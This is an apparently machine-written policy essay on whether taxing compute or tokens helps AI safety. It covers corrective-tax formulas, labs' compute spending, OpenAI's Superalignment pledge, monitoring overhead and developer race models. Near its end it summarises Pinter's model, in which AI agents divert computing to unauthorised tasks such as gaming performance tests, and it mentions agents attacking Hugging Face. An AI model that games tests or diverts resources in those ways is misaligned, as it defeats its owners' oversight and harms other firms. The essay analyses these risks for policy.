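Economists who start from production efficiency have found cases where a government should give some of it up, usually because it cannot tax different kinds of workers differently. It sees what people earn, but it may not be able to set one tax schedule for workers whose jobs robots can do and another for everyone else. A tax on robots raises the first group's wages relative to the second's, which redistributes income in a way that an income tax alone cannot.

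In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that a temporary tax on robots is justified. In their model, people choose an occupation when young, and older workers in routine jobs can no longer switch. The government should tax robots until those workers retire, then set the rate to zero, since younger people have been able to choose other work.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Costinot and Werning derived a formula for the best tax on robots, using estimates of how robots affect wages at different income levels. With US estimates, the formula gave a tax of roughly 1% to 3.7%. They also showed that the best tax may fall as automation spreads and inequality grows, so more disruption does not automatically justify a higher rate.

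Korinek and Lockwood report a related argument by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that, when redistribution is costly, a tax on technology that replaces workers can steer inventors towards technology that makes workers more productive. A compute or token tax could do the same. This approach stops working once labour has lost most of its value, because there is little valuable labour left to make more productive.

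All these exceptions depend on wages, so they could justify taxing a safe warehouse robot but not a dangerous experiment that displaces no workers.

### The exception for harm

Harm to other people is a different reason to change what firms do. A corrective tax on a factory's smoke is deliberately not neutral, because it discourages pollution. But the tax has to match the harm, and the harm from compute depends on how the buyer uses it.

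Suppose each unit of compute used for capability work does harm worth 10 to other people, and each unit used for safety work does them good worth 5. Capability work accounts for 90% of use and safety work for 10%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A government that could tell the two uses apart would tax capability work at 10 per unit and subsidize safety work at 5 per unit. If it could set only one rate for both, it would have to compromise between the two.

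Peter Diamond worked out the rule for this kind of compromise in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (1973). A buyer keeps buying compute until the last unit is worth just what it costs, which is the price p plus the tax t. If the buyer gives up that unit, society saves the p it took to supply, avoids the harm h, and loses the p + t that the unit was worth to the buyer. The net gain is h − t. Now let r₁ be the number of units by which capability use falls when the tax rises by 1, and r₂ the same for safety use. Raising the tax slightly is worthwhile as long as r₁(h₁ − t) + r₂(h₂ − t) is positive. The best rate is where this sum reaches zero:

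t = (r₁h₁ + r₂h₂) / (r₁ + r₂)

The best single rate is an average of the two harms, weighted by how strongly each use responds to the tax, with the benefit of safety work counted as a harm of −5. If both uses respond in proportion to how much compute they use, the weights are 0.9 for capability work and 0.1 for safety work, and the best rate is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5, or 8.5. That rate is 1.5 too low for capability compute and 13.5 too high for safety compute, which should receive a subsidy of 5 instead of paying 8.5.

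If each use also falls by a constant amount for every unit of tax, the loss from taxing it at the wrong rate is proportional to that amount times the square of the gap between the actual rate and the right one. A single rate of 8.5 then removes about 78% of the loss that society would suffer with no tax. A government could therefore be right to impose the tax even though overcharging safety work, which is only a tenth of use, causes nine-tenths of the remaining loss.

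The best rate falls if safety compute responds more strongly to price. If it is twice as responsive for its size, its weight doubles to 0.2, and the best rate is (9 − 1) / 1.1, or about 7.3. Safety compute could be more responsive if safety groups have fixed grants and must cut their computing when its price rises, while a developer expecting large profits from its next model pays the higher price. But with these numbers, safety compute would have to be eighteen times as responsive before the best rate reached zero.

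The calculation assumes that the harm from one kind of work does not depend on the amount of the other. But a safety test may be worth more when developers are building more dangerous models, and developers may react to what their rivals do. If either happens, the harm per unit would change as the tax changed, and the government could not find the best rate from a single pair of numbers.

Whether a tax is neutral between firms' choices therefore doesn't determine whether it is good for safety. A token tax that exempts businesses leaves a developer's mix of research as it would be with no tax. In the example, that mix has too much capability compute and too little safety compute. Charging the developer 10 for capability compute and paying it 5 for safety compute would correct both, but it would not be neutral, because it deliberately changes what the developer chooses.

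## Which kind of work uses more of the taxed input

A uniform tax on compute affects safety and capability work equally only if both have the same *compute share*, the fraction of a project's cost spent on computing. Laboratories publish too little for anyone to calculate this share for either kind of work, and the best figure for safety work covers one week at one company.

### The compute-share formula

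Suppose safety work spends a share s of its budget on compute and capability work a share k. If cloud suppliers pass on a levy at rate t in full, the cost of a safety project rises by a factor of 1 + ts and the cost of a capability project by 1 + tk. The *relative cost* of safety work, which is the cost of a unit of safety work divided by the cost of a unit of capability work, therefore changes by the factor

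(1 + ts) / (1 + tk)

In the earlier example, compute made up 60% of the safety project's costs and 90% of the capability project's. A 10% levy on compute raises their costs by 6% and 9%, so safety work becomes about 2.8% cheaper relative to capability work (1.06 / 1.09 ≈ 0.972), even though both cost more. If compute made up 95% of the safety project's costs, safety work would instead become about 0.5% more expensive relative to capability work.

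For a small levy, the relative cost of safety and capability work changes by roughly the levy rate multiplied by the difference between the taxed input's shares of their costs. If the shares differ by ten percentage points, a 10% levy changes the relative cost by about 1%. Even if safety work used no compute and capability work used nothing else, a 10% levy on compute would make safety work only 9.1% cheaper relative to capability work. If suppliers absorbed half the levy, these effects would be about half as large.

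### Replacing compute with people

The formula assumes that nobody changes how they work. A team that faces a higher price for compute may instead run fewer experiments and have its researchers spend more time choosing them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a team that minimises its costs always spends 45% of its budget on compute. After a 10% levy on compute, it buys about 9% less compute with the same budget, and each unit of progress costs 4.4% more. If the team could not substitute labour for compute, each unit would cost 4.5% more, so the simple formula is close enough for a levy of this size. If a levy doubled the price of compute, the cost would rise by 37% with substitution and 45% without.

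Substitution may be harder in some work than this model assumes. Tom's Hardware describes a dispute between Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and the research group Epoch AI. Davidson thinks a shortage of compute might not slow AI-driven software progress until late in the process. Epoch AI replies that progress would stall much sooner if compute and thinking are complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Capability researchers would then find a levy harder to work around.

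The dispute concerns capability research, and safety work varies a good deal in how easily it can replace compute with human labor. A team that uses a model to read transcripts could go back to having people read them, but finding out whether a new model behaves differently when it detects a test requires running the model.

### How safety work can become relatively cheaper and still shrink

How much of each kind of work a company does after a levy depends on its teams' budgets as well as on relative costs. Suppose a safety team has a fixed budget and spends 60% of it on compute. After a 10% levy on compute, it could do 94.3% of its earlier work. A capability team that spends 90% of a fixed budget on compute could do only 91.7%. But if investors increase the capability team's budget by 9% to cover the levy, it could do as much work as before, and only the safety team would do less.

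The loss can be much larger when both teams share one budget. Suppose a company spends 900 on capability work and 100 on safety work, with the same compute shares. After the levy, the same research would cost 981 plus 106. If the company keeps its total budget at 1,000 and protects all its capability work, it has 19 left for safety, enough for about 18% of its earlier safety work. If it cut both budgets in proportion, it would lose about 8% of each. The levy is the same in both cases, so the loss of safety work depends far more on what the managers protect than on the 2.8% change in relative cost.

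### What laboratories spend

Epoch AI broke down the spending of three developers in 2025. Compute for research and for serving customers made up about 70% of total costs at Anthropic, 57% at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese companies that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed on the stock exchange. The Anthropic figures are less certain because Epoch AI derived them from press reports, including a report of the company's own projections.

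These totals include sales, administration and the cost of answering customers' questions. Compute's share of research spending is at least about 59% at Anthropic, 51% at MiniMax and 60% at Z.ai. These minimums exclude the compute that serves customers and count all the companies' other spending as research. The true shares must be higher, because some of that spending had nothing to do with research. Capability work probably uses most of the research compute, so its compute share is likely to be above these minimums too, but the accounts don't show whether it reaches 90%.

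Anthropic estimates that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company called the estimate conservative because, when compute advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow down.

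The 6% is the share of the company's compute spending that goes to safety work, while s in the formula is the share of safety spending that goes to compute. Calculating s from the 6% also requires knowing how much of the company's spending on people and other inputs goes to safety. Safety work is less compute-heavy than capability work only if it receives more than 6% of that other spending.

The table shows how much the answer depends on this missing number. The calculation is based on Anthropic's 2025 spending of $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.9 billion on everything other than compute. It counts all of the $2.9 billion as research costs and assumes that the 6% also held in 2025. The values in the first column are hypothetical.

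| Safety work's share of non-compute costs | Compute share of safety work | Compute share of capability work | Change in relative cost of safety work under a 10% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 74% | 58% | 1.5% dearer |
| 6% | 59% | 59% | none |
| 10% | 46% | 60% | 1.3% cheaper |
| 20% | 30% | 62% | 3.1% cheaper |

One of Anthropic's caveats points towards the lower rows. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveat that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research relies more on human expertise. Safety work could therefore plausibly take more than 6% of the staff costs, but the caveat concerns only some projects and includes no salary figures.

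Regular disclosure would help. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the purpose of each job on their chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, after an outside auditor checks them. They would count any compute that improves capability at all as capability compute. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's, so the same week's work could yield a safety share below 6%. They think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be as large as the entire safety share. Their plan would also leave out wages, which the formula needs.

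Nobody appears to have published a comparable breakdown for university or non-profit safety groups. A group that spends a fifth of its grant on compute would lose about 2% of its work to a 10% levy, and one that spends three-fifths would lose nearly 6%.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team never received anything close to that, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with its work. The sources said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and by then it had disbanded the team of about 25 people.

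Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The New Yorker later put its actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said it had always meant the pledge to cover safety efforts across the company and was still upholding it. No public accounts show how much compute those efforts received.

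The promise was also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The promise covered only compute "secured to date", meaning what OpenAI had in July 2023, so at 5% a year the team's share would have fallen below 2% once the company's total compute had tripled.

OpenAI's managers set compute allocations every quarter and decided on requests for extra capacity in between. A safety team in such a company doesn't see a price for compute, so a levy affects it only if managers respond by cutting its allocation. The promised 20% was also ten to twenty times the reported 1% or 2%, whereas a 10% levy would reduce the work of a team with a fixed budget by at most about 9%.

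### Whether safety work is becoming compute-heavy

Monitoring is the clearest example of safety work that runs almost entirely on compute. In August 2026, OpenAI began using a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the increase. That month, the company also planned to monitor its models' reasoning in all workloads connected to tools, which would extend monitoring to more of its computing. The 20% is OpenAI's own figure and excludes the wages of the people who build the system and read its alerts.

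Anthropic's figures suggest that people do little of the checking. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August 2026, and that software screened every action before an agent carried it out. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and the software blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and, according to Business Today, sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. Staff costs for 50 cases a week are probably small compared with the cost of screening a billion decisions a month, so compute's share of monitoring costs could be close to 95%, the level at which the formula gives safety work a higher relative cost.

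Compute is also becoming a larger share of the cost of evaluation as models take on longer tasks. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, a test of 500 short questions that uses 2,000 tokens per question needs a million tokens and costs $5. If the 500 questions are instead long tasks that an agent attempts 20 times each, using two million tokens per attempt, the test needs 20 billion tokens and costs $100,000. If researchers' wages for preparing and analysing either test come to $40,000, compute's share of the total cost rises from almost nothing to 71%.

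AI agents can also take over some of the research. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) worked on such agents, called automated alignment researchers, at Anthropic. Suppose agents replace 30 of the 40 in wages in the earlier safety project and need 15 of extra compute. The project now costs 85, of which 75 is compute, so its compute share rises from 60% to 88%. A 10% levy would then raise its cost by 8.8% instead of 6%, nearly as much as the 9% increase for capability work with a 90% compute share. The safety team would still save money by using the agents, because the project would cost 92.5 with the levy, compared with 106 without the agents.

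Press accounts disagree about what a 12% figure for Anthropic's research compute measures. Soni and Business Today report that safety work used 12% of the compute for research done by AI, which would be twice its share of Anthropic's research compute overall. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research of every kind used 12% of research compute, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety's share.

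Capability work is becoming automated too, so a rising compute share makes safety work relatively more expensive under a levy only if it rises faster than the compute share of capability work. Automation could also push both shares so high that they are nearly equal, and a uniform levy on compute would then barely change the relative cost.

### Levies on training and levies on inference

A government could instead tax only training or only inference. Monitoring is inference, because one model reads what another has produced. Most evaluation is inference too.

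Suppose a developer spends 100 on a training run and 20 on monitoring it, which matches the 20% overhead that OpenAI reports. A levy on all compute would leave the overhead at 20%, as in the earlier example of one model checking another. A 10% levy on training alone would raise the cost of training to 110 and reduce the overhead to 18.2%. A 10% levy on inference alone would raise the cost of monitoring, which uses inference, to 22 and increase the overhead to 22%. A training levy therefore lowers the relative cost of monitoring and an inference levy raises it, but only by about two percentage points.

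A tax's effect on capability work depends on how the law defines training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs that produced released models took only 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training material that models write) and models that the companies never released.

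A 10% levy on final runs alone would thus have raised OpenAI's research compute costs by about 1% and MiniMax's by a little over 2%. The levy would not apply to most safety experiments, but it would apply to the part of a final run that trains the model to refuse dangerous requests.

Developers could also avoid a training levy by moving work into forms of compute that the law doesn't count. A joint article by Epoch AI and a Google DeepMind policy newsletter gives the example of phi-4, a language model whose makers used another model to write much of its training text. Generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. If the law treated text generation as inference, a training levy wouldn't cover it.

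A levy proportional to compute is also poorly matched to the capability gained from that compute. In the same article, Epoch AI estimates that the stage that taught OpenAI's o1 model to reason at length used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o, an earlier model. Scores on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI is partly guessing, since OpenAI has not published the compute figures or confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. If the estimate is right, a 10% levy on that extra stage would have cost less than 1% of GPT-4o's pre-training bill, so it would hardly have discouraged one of the largest capability gains of the period.

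An inference levy would tax capability work as well as safety work. *Reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by trial and error, uses inference to generate huge numbers of attempts. Dean and Larsen class these attempts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the coding agents that a company's own staff use. A levy on that category would raise the cost of all three. A lawmaker who wanted to spare safety work would have to exempt evaluation and monitoring by name, which again raises the problem of telling safety work from capability work.

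A tax only on what customers buy would affect research less directly. If customers bought fewer tokens, the developer could use the spare chips for either kind of research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research during a period of very rapid progress. Taking compute from customers early on and giving it to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one version of the model and from 25% to 14% in another. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also takes compute from capability research. The probabilities follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that a regulator sets rules for how compute is used, whereas a tax on customers' tokens would leave the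 developer free to put every spare chip into capability research.

### A levy compared with falling prices

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A 10% levy offsets about three weeks of that decline at the slower rate (52 × log 1.1 / log 5) and about two weeks at the faster rate. At the two-hundredfold annual fall in token prices mentioned earlier, it would offset less than one week.

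Developers' budgets are also growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. At that rate, spending would grow by 10% in four to five weeks. A company whose budget is growing this fast could pay the levy and still buy far more compute than the year before.

But a given level of performance gets cheaper partly because developers find ways to get the same answers from smaller models and fewer calculations, and these savings don't reduce the rent on a chip. If that rent fell by 30% a year, for example, it would take about 14 weeks to offset a 10% levy, whereas flat rents would never offset it.

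A levy on compute affects a team less if the team can switch to cheaper models. A team that uses a model to sort transcripts can switch as soon as a cheaper one is good enough, and the savings soon far exceed the levy. A team that studies the newest and most capable models can't do this, because an older or smaller model may not show the behaviour it is looking for. If that team needs the same number of chip-hours for each experiment and pays for them from a fixed grant, a 10% levy means it can run about 9% fewer experiments.

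## What formal models predict when developers compete

The compute-share formula shows how a levy changes one developer's costs, but it doesn't account for rivals. A company in a race might respond to more expensive compute by cutting safety work first, or it might slow down because its rivals must slow down too. Economists mostly study AI taxes and AI races separately. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, found that a government should start taxing AI when cognitive workers begin to consider manual jobs. Their result concerns incentives to work, not safety. Jensen and colleagues combine the two subjects in a model where developers race each other, buy compute at a price that an outside party can change, and divide that compute between performance and safety.

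### A race with compute as the only input

Each developer buys some compute for performance, Xₚ, and some for safety, Xₛ, at a price r per unit. Two equations turn compute into results:

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is the performance of the developer's system and s is its safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponent β is the percentage gain in performance from spending 1% more compute on performance, and α is the equivalent for safety. If β is 0.5, doubling the compute spent on performance raises performance by about 41%.

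The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is 1.5, that 41% gain in performance cuts s by about 41% unless the developer also spends more on safety. If θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety, and if it is negative, better systems are easier to make safe.

The model treats s as odds. A developer with s = 4 is four times as likely to avoid causing a disaster as to cause one, so its chance of avoiding one is s / (1 + s), or 80%. In the main version, either developer can cause a disaster independently. With two developers at odds of 4, the chance σ that neither does is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. In another version, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, so the chance of a safe outcome is 80%.

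A developer's chance of winning, q, is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. If one system scores 3 and the other 1, the better one wins three times in four. The winner gets a prize of 1, unless there is a disaster. In that case nobody gets the prize and each developer pays a cost d. A developer's expected payoff in the main version is

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

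The developers choose at the same time, and Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. Competition leads developers to shift compute towards performance because improving performance takes some of a rival's chance of winning, while improving safety protects the rival's prize as well as the developer's own.

A uniform compute tax raises r for every developer. Because compute is the only input, the tax raises the cost of safety and capability work by the same percentage, so their relative cost would not change under the formula from the previous section. The tax can still change safety because developers buy less compute.

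### When a higher price makes a disaster less likely

Jensen and colleagues claim that when developers are identical, a higher compute price raises the chance of a safe outcome if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

The reason lies in what happens to safety when a developer scales both kinds of work up or down together. Putting the equation for performance into the equation for safety gives

s = (A / B^θ) × Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ)

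If the developer multiplies both amounts of compute by c, it multiplies s by c^(α − θβ). The extra safety compute raises s through α, and the extra performance lowers it through θβ. If θβ is larger than α, using more of both kinds of compute makes the system less safe, which economists would call negative returns to scale. A tax that makes everyone buy less compute reduces the danger in this case, but increases it if θβ is smaller than α.

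Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the threshold at θ = 1, and two developers start with safety odds of 4 each. If both halve their compute without changing how they divide it, the result depends on θ:

| θ | Change in each developer's odds | New odds | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | × 1.19 | 4.76 | 64% → 68% |
| 0.5 | × 0.84 | 3.36 | 64% → 59% |

This example only illustrates the scaling, because real developers would also reconsider how they split compute between safety and performance. In the model's equilibrium, with d set to zero, doubling the price of compute makes each developer buy roughly half as much. With θ at 1.5, the chance of a safe outcome rises only to about 66%, because developers whose systems have become safer move some compute to performance, reducing safety's share from 50% to about 46%. With θ at 0.5, the chance falls only to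 about 61%, because developers raise safety's share from 33% to 36%.

A 10% levy has much less effect than doubling the price. In the same equilibrium, it would raise the chance of a safe outcome from 64% to about 64.3% if θ is 1.5, and lower it to about 63.5% if θ is 0.5.

The condition is reversed in the introduction to Jensen and colleagues' paper, but the abstract, the equations and the claim itself are consistent. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary for a general audience, Jensen writes that making compute more expensive is likely to improve safety if safety research will need a growing share of compute as systems become more capable. Jensen calls this a reframing of the idea that slowing AI development may make it safer.

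Nobody has measured θ. Jensen and colleagues based their performance equation on many experiments in which performance follows this kind of power law, but they found far less research on how safety grows with compute. One result they cite may favour cheaper compute. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as the models grow, but they measured size by the number of parameters, which tends to rise with compute but is not the same thing.

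Changes in monitoring overhead could eventually help indicate whether a levy improves safety. If a developer could keep increasingly capable systems equally safe by devoting a constant fraction of its compute to safety, θ would equal α/β and a uniform levy would have no effect on safety in this model. The 20% overhead that OpenAI reports for its monitoring would suggest that a levy helps only if it rose with each generation of models, and monitoring is only one part of safety work.

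### Unequal prices and exemptions

In this model, exempting one developer from a levy is the same as subsidising it, because its compute becomes cheaper than its rivals'. Jensen and colleagues found that a very large subsidy to one developer can make the chance of a safe outcome as high as one likes, provided a disaster has some cost. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that nobody else can really compete, so it can spend its cheap compute on safety instead of putting everything into performance.

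A modest subsidy can instead reduce safety. When Jensen and colleagues held one developer's price fixed and gradually lowered the other's, safety fell at first, unless θ was low, and recovered only when the discount became large. Exempting one developer from a 10% levy lowers its price by about 9% relative to its rivals', which is far too little to end the race. The result for very large subsidies also depends on the prize being fixed. If developers valued a better system for its own sake, the leader would have reason to keep spending on performance even without a rival.

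The effect of a discount also depends on which developer gets it. In one set of calculations, one developer was twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and the subsidised developer paid half price, as if a government had imposed a 100% levy and exempted only that developer. When θ was high, subsidising neither developer was safest. When θ was somewhat lower, subsidising the more productive developer was safest, because it widened that developer's lead and eased some of the competitive pressure on it. Subsidising the weaker developer narrowed the gap, which gave both more reason to cut corners. An exemption for small developers might have the same effect if they are also behind.

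When θ was low, which developer it was better to help depended on who could cause a disaster. If either developer could, it was better to help the less productive one, because a wider gap would have pushed that developer to neglect safety. If only the winner could, it was better to help the more productive one unless θ was below −1.

Exempting developers that take safety seriously is not always the safer choice. Jensen and colleagues considered a developer that believes safety is hard to achieve, competing with one that believes it is easy. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the overconfident developer is extremely overconfident, subsidising the cautious developer is better. If their beliefs differ less, subsidising the overconfident developer can be better.

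The same pattern appeared in many cases when the cautious developer was the one that expected to lose more from a disaster. Cheaper compute for that developer makes its rival take more risks to keep up, and the cautious developer's own spending may not make up for this. Cheaper compute for the risk-taker eases the pressure on it to keep up, while the cautious developer still won't sacrifice much safety to compete.

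### Where the results might not hold

Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model on a computer for a finite set of parameter values, concentrating on those they thought most plausible. They accepted a claim if it held at every point they tested, but did not prove it mathematically. They describe the claims as robust observations about the model rather than strict results.

The model also has only one input. A real developer could replace some compute with researchers, so a levy would change the relative cost of safety work as well as its scale. If compute makes up a smaller share of the cost of safety work than of capability work, the change in relative cost favours safety even where θ is below the threshold. Nobody has worked out whether this effect would be larger than the effect of the change in scale.

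The modelling also assumes that developers can't enter or leave the race. A high enough levy might make some developers quit, leaving fewer rivals, or discourage new ones from entering. Faivre and Cen warn that firms could move their data centres and model training to places with lower taxes. If only some developers can move, a levy meant to be uniform leaves developers facing different prices, and the results about subsidies become more relevant than the first claim.

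*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competitors affects a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes them put more of it into speed and raises the risk of doom once AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

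Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom changes sign at that critical number of firms. A compute levy that left every firm with fewer resources would therefore delay AGI, but whether it also made AGI safer would depend on how many firms were racing. Jensen and colleagues found that the effect on safety depends on the technology parameters α, β and θ. In both models, cutting every firm's resources can raise or lower the risk, but a regulator would need different facts under each to predict which.

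A delay may also be worth less to developers than to everyone else. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats safety testing as the step that largely decides whether AGI brings a large gain or systemic ruin. Yet developers undervalue the option to wait because they see coming second as a threat to their existence. A levy that every rival pays would not remove that fear, since one of them would still come second.

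### Penalties and rewards tied to conduct

Jensen concludes in the summary that "simply changing prices" does not look like an especially promising way to improve safety, and that taxes or subsidies tied to what developers do are "probably much better". Jensen's example is a discount on compute for developers that pass a safety audit.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) studied incentives of this kind in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. In their model, two developers race over an average of W rounds for a large prize B. A safe developer pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability p a disaster wipes out everything it has gained. Developers copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

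If two developers both work safely, each expects half of the prize B after W rounds, or B/(2W) per round. If both work unsafely, they finish s times faster but lose the prize with probability p, so each expects (1 − p)sB/(2W) per round. Safe development is better for the group if (1 − p)s < 1, which is the same as p > 1 − 1/s.

An individual developer has more to gain from being unsafe than the group does, because it can beat a safe rival and take the whole prize. If it is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival, safety is its better choice only when the risk from unsafe development, p, is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, this threshold is 78%, while the threshold for the group is 33%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without any incentive. Below 33%, the risk is worth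 taking even for the group. Between the two, the group would be better off if everyone were safe, but developers drift towards unsafe work.

Han and colleagues then let safe developers slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, though doing so also slowed the punisher. Such penalties reduced unsafe development in the middle range, even when they slowed the punisher as much as the rival. But below 33%, penalties that slowed the rival a lot and the punisher only a little suppressed fast development that would have been better for the group, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

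Rewards avoid this problem. Safe developers can speed up other safe developers by sharing knowledge or staff, which helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. In the middle range, rewards were generally no more effective than penalties, except when they slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient much more. Rewards did no harm below 33%. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and suggest penalties when early evidence shows that the danger is high.

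Jensen and colleagues describe these incentives as government taxes and subsidies, but in their model other developers impose them, and they change a developer's speed rather than its money. A uniform compute levy that slowed safe and unsafe developers by the same proportion would leave s at 1.5 and both thresholds unchanged. If safe development used more compute per step, the levy would slow it more and raise s. An increase from 1.5 to 1.6 would raise the upper threshold from 78% to 79%, so slightly more developers would need an incentive to be safe.

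A government can also set a minimum safety standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and another that adapts it for a particular use. The companies invest in turn, share the revenue, and must each meet a minimum standard. In this model, a weak standard can lower safety. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) does not find this effect in a model with one provider and several competing customers. Tsoy attributes the difference to how the earlier model represents the cost of safety and to the fact that it does not model competition or bargaining directly. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard raises safety investment, but a strict one lowers profits and could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

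### A tax on tokens and the companies that buy them

Tsoy's model also helps in thinking about token taxes. In it, several firms, such as travel agencies, pay a provider for a language model that lowers their costs. The language model sometimes makes harmful mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice, and the firms bear the resulting losses. Both the provider and the firms can collect data to train the language model to be safer. Tsoy considers everyday failures like these and leaves out catastrophic risks.

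Competition generally makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The provider may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates give it less than the full benefit of the safety it adds.

Tsoy compares a fee per token with a fixed subscription. The fee per token makes every sale more expensive for the firm, so the firm sells less and uses the model less. The subscription costs the same however much the firm sells, so it does not change those decisions. Economists draw the same distinction between a per-unit tax and a lump-sum tax, and a token tax paid by businesses would clearly work like the fee per token.

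Such a tax would weaken firms' reason to invest in safety, because a safer model saves money on every sale and the tax would reduce sales. Suppose a token tax reduces each firm's sales by 10% and the rate of preventable accidents is inversely proportional to the amount of safety data. If the provider did not respond, each firm would do best to train on about 5% less safety data. The rate of preventable accidents per use would then rise by about 5%, but their total number would fall by about 5% because there would be fewer sales. Whether the tax made AI safer would therefore depend on whether safety was measured by accidents per use or total accidents.

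A tax that exempted sales between businesses would avoid this effect on the firms' costs. The calculation also does not apply to catastrophic risks, where a single failure might matter more than the average rate.

### When AI agents divert the computing

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) considers danger from the AI systems themselves, rather than from developers' choices as in the models above. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that hand their computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test without writing the software its owner wanted. The agent's objective gives weight to both the firm's profit and the agent's score on the unauthorised task, and the owner can't directly control how the agent uses the capacity.

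Diversion by many agents makes a common loss more likely, meaning an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output. Pinter points to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a reminder that one firm's agents can harm other firms. If X is the total capacity that agents divert, the probability of a common loss is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

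where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is.

Market prices restrain the agents to some extent. When agents divert more computing from useful work, firms have less of it for their employees to work with, so firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful computing more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to useful work. But the risk of a common loss weakens this restraint, because it reduces the profit that the firm can expect to keep without changing the agent's score on the unauthorised task.

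If the second effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. In one of Pinter's examples, where a common loss destroys 99% of output, agents might divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The probability of a loss is about 14% at the lowest level and 99% at the highest. If agents expect little diversion, useful work pays well and they divert little, but if they expect a lot, they can end up diverting a lot.

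### Why a small cut in capacity can help

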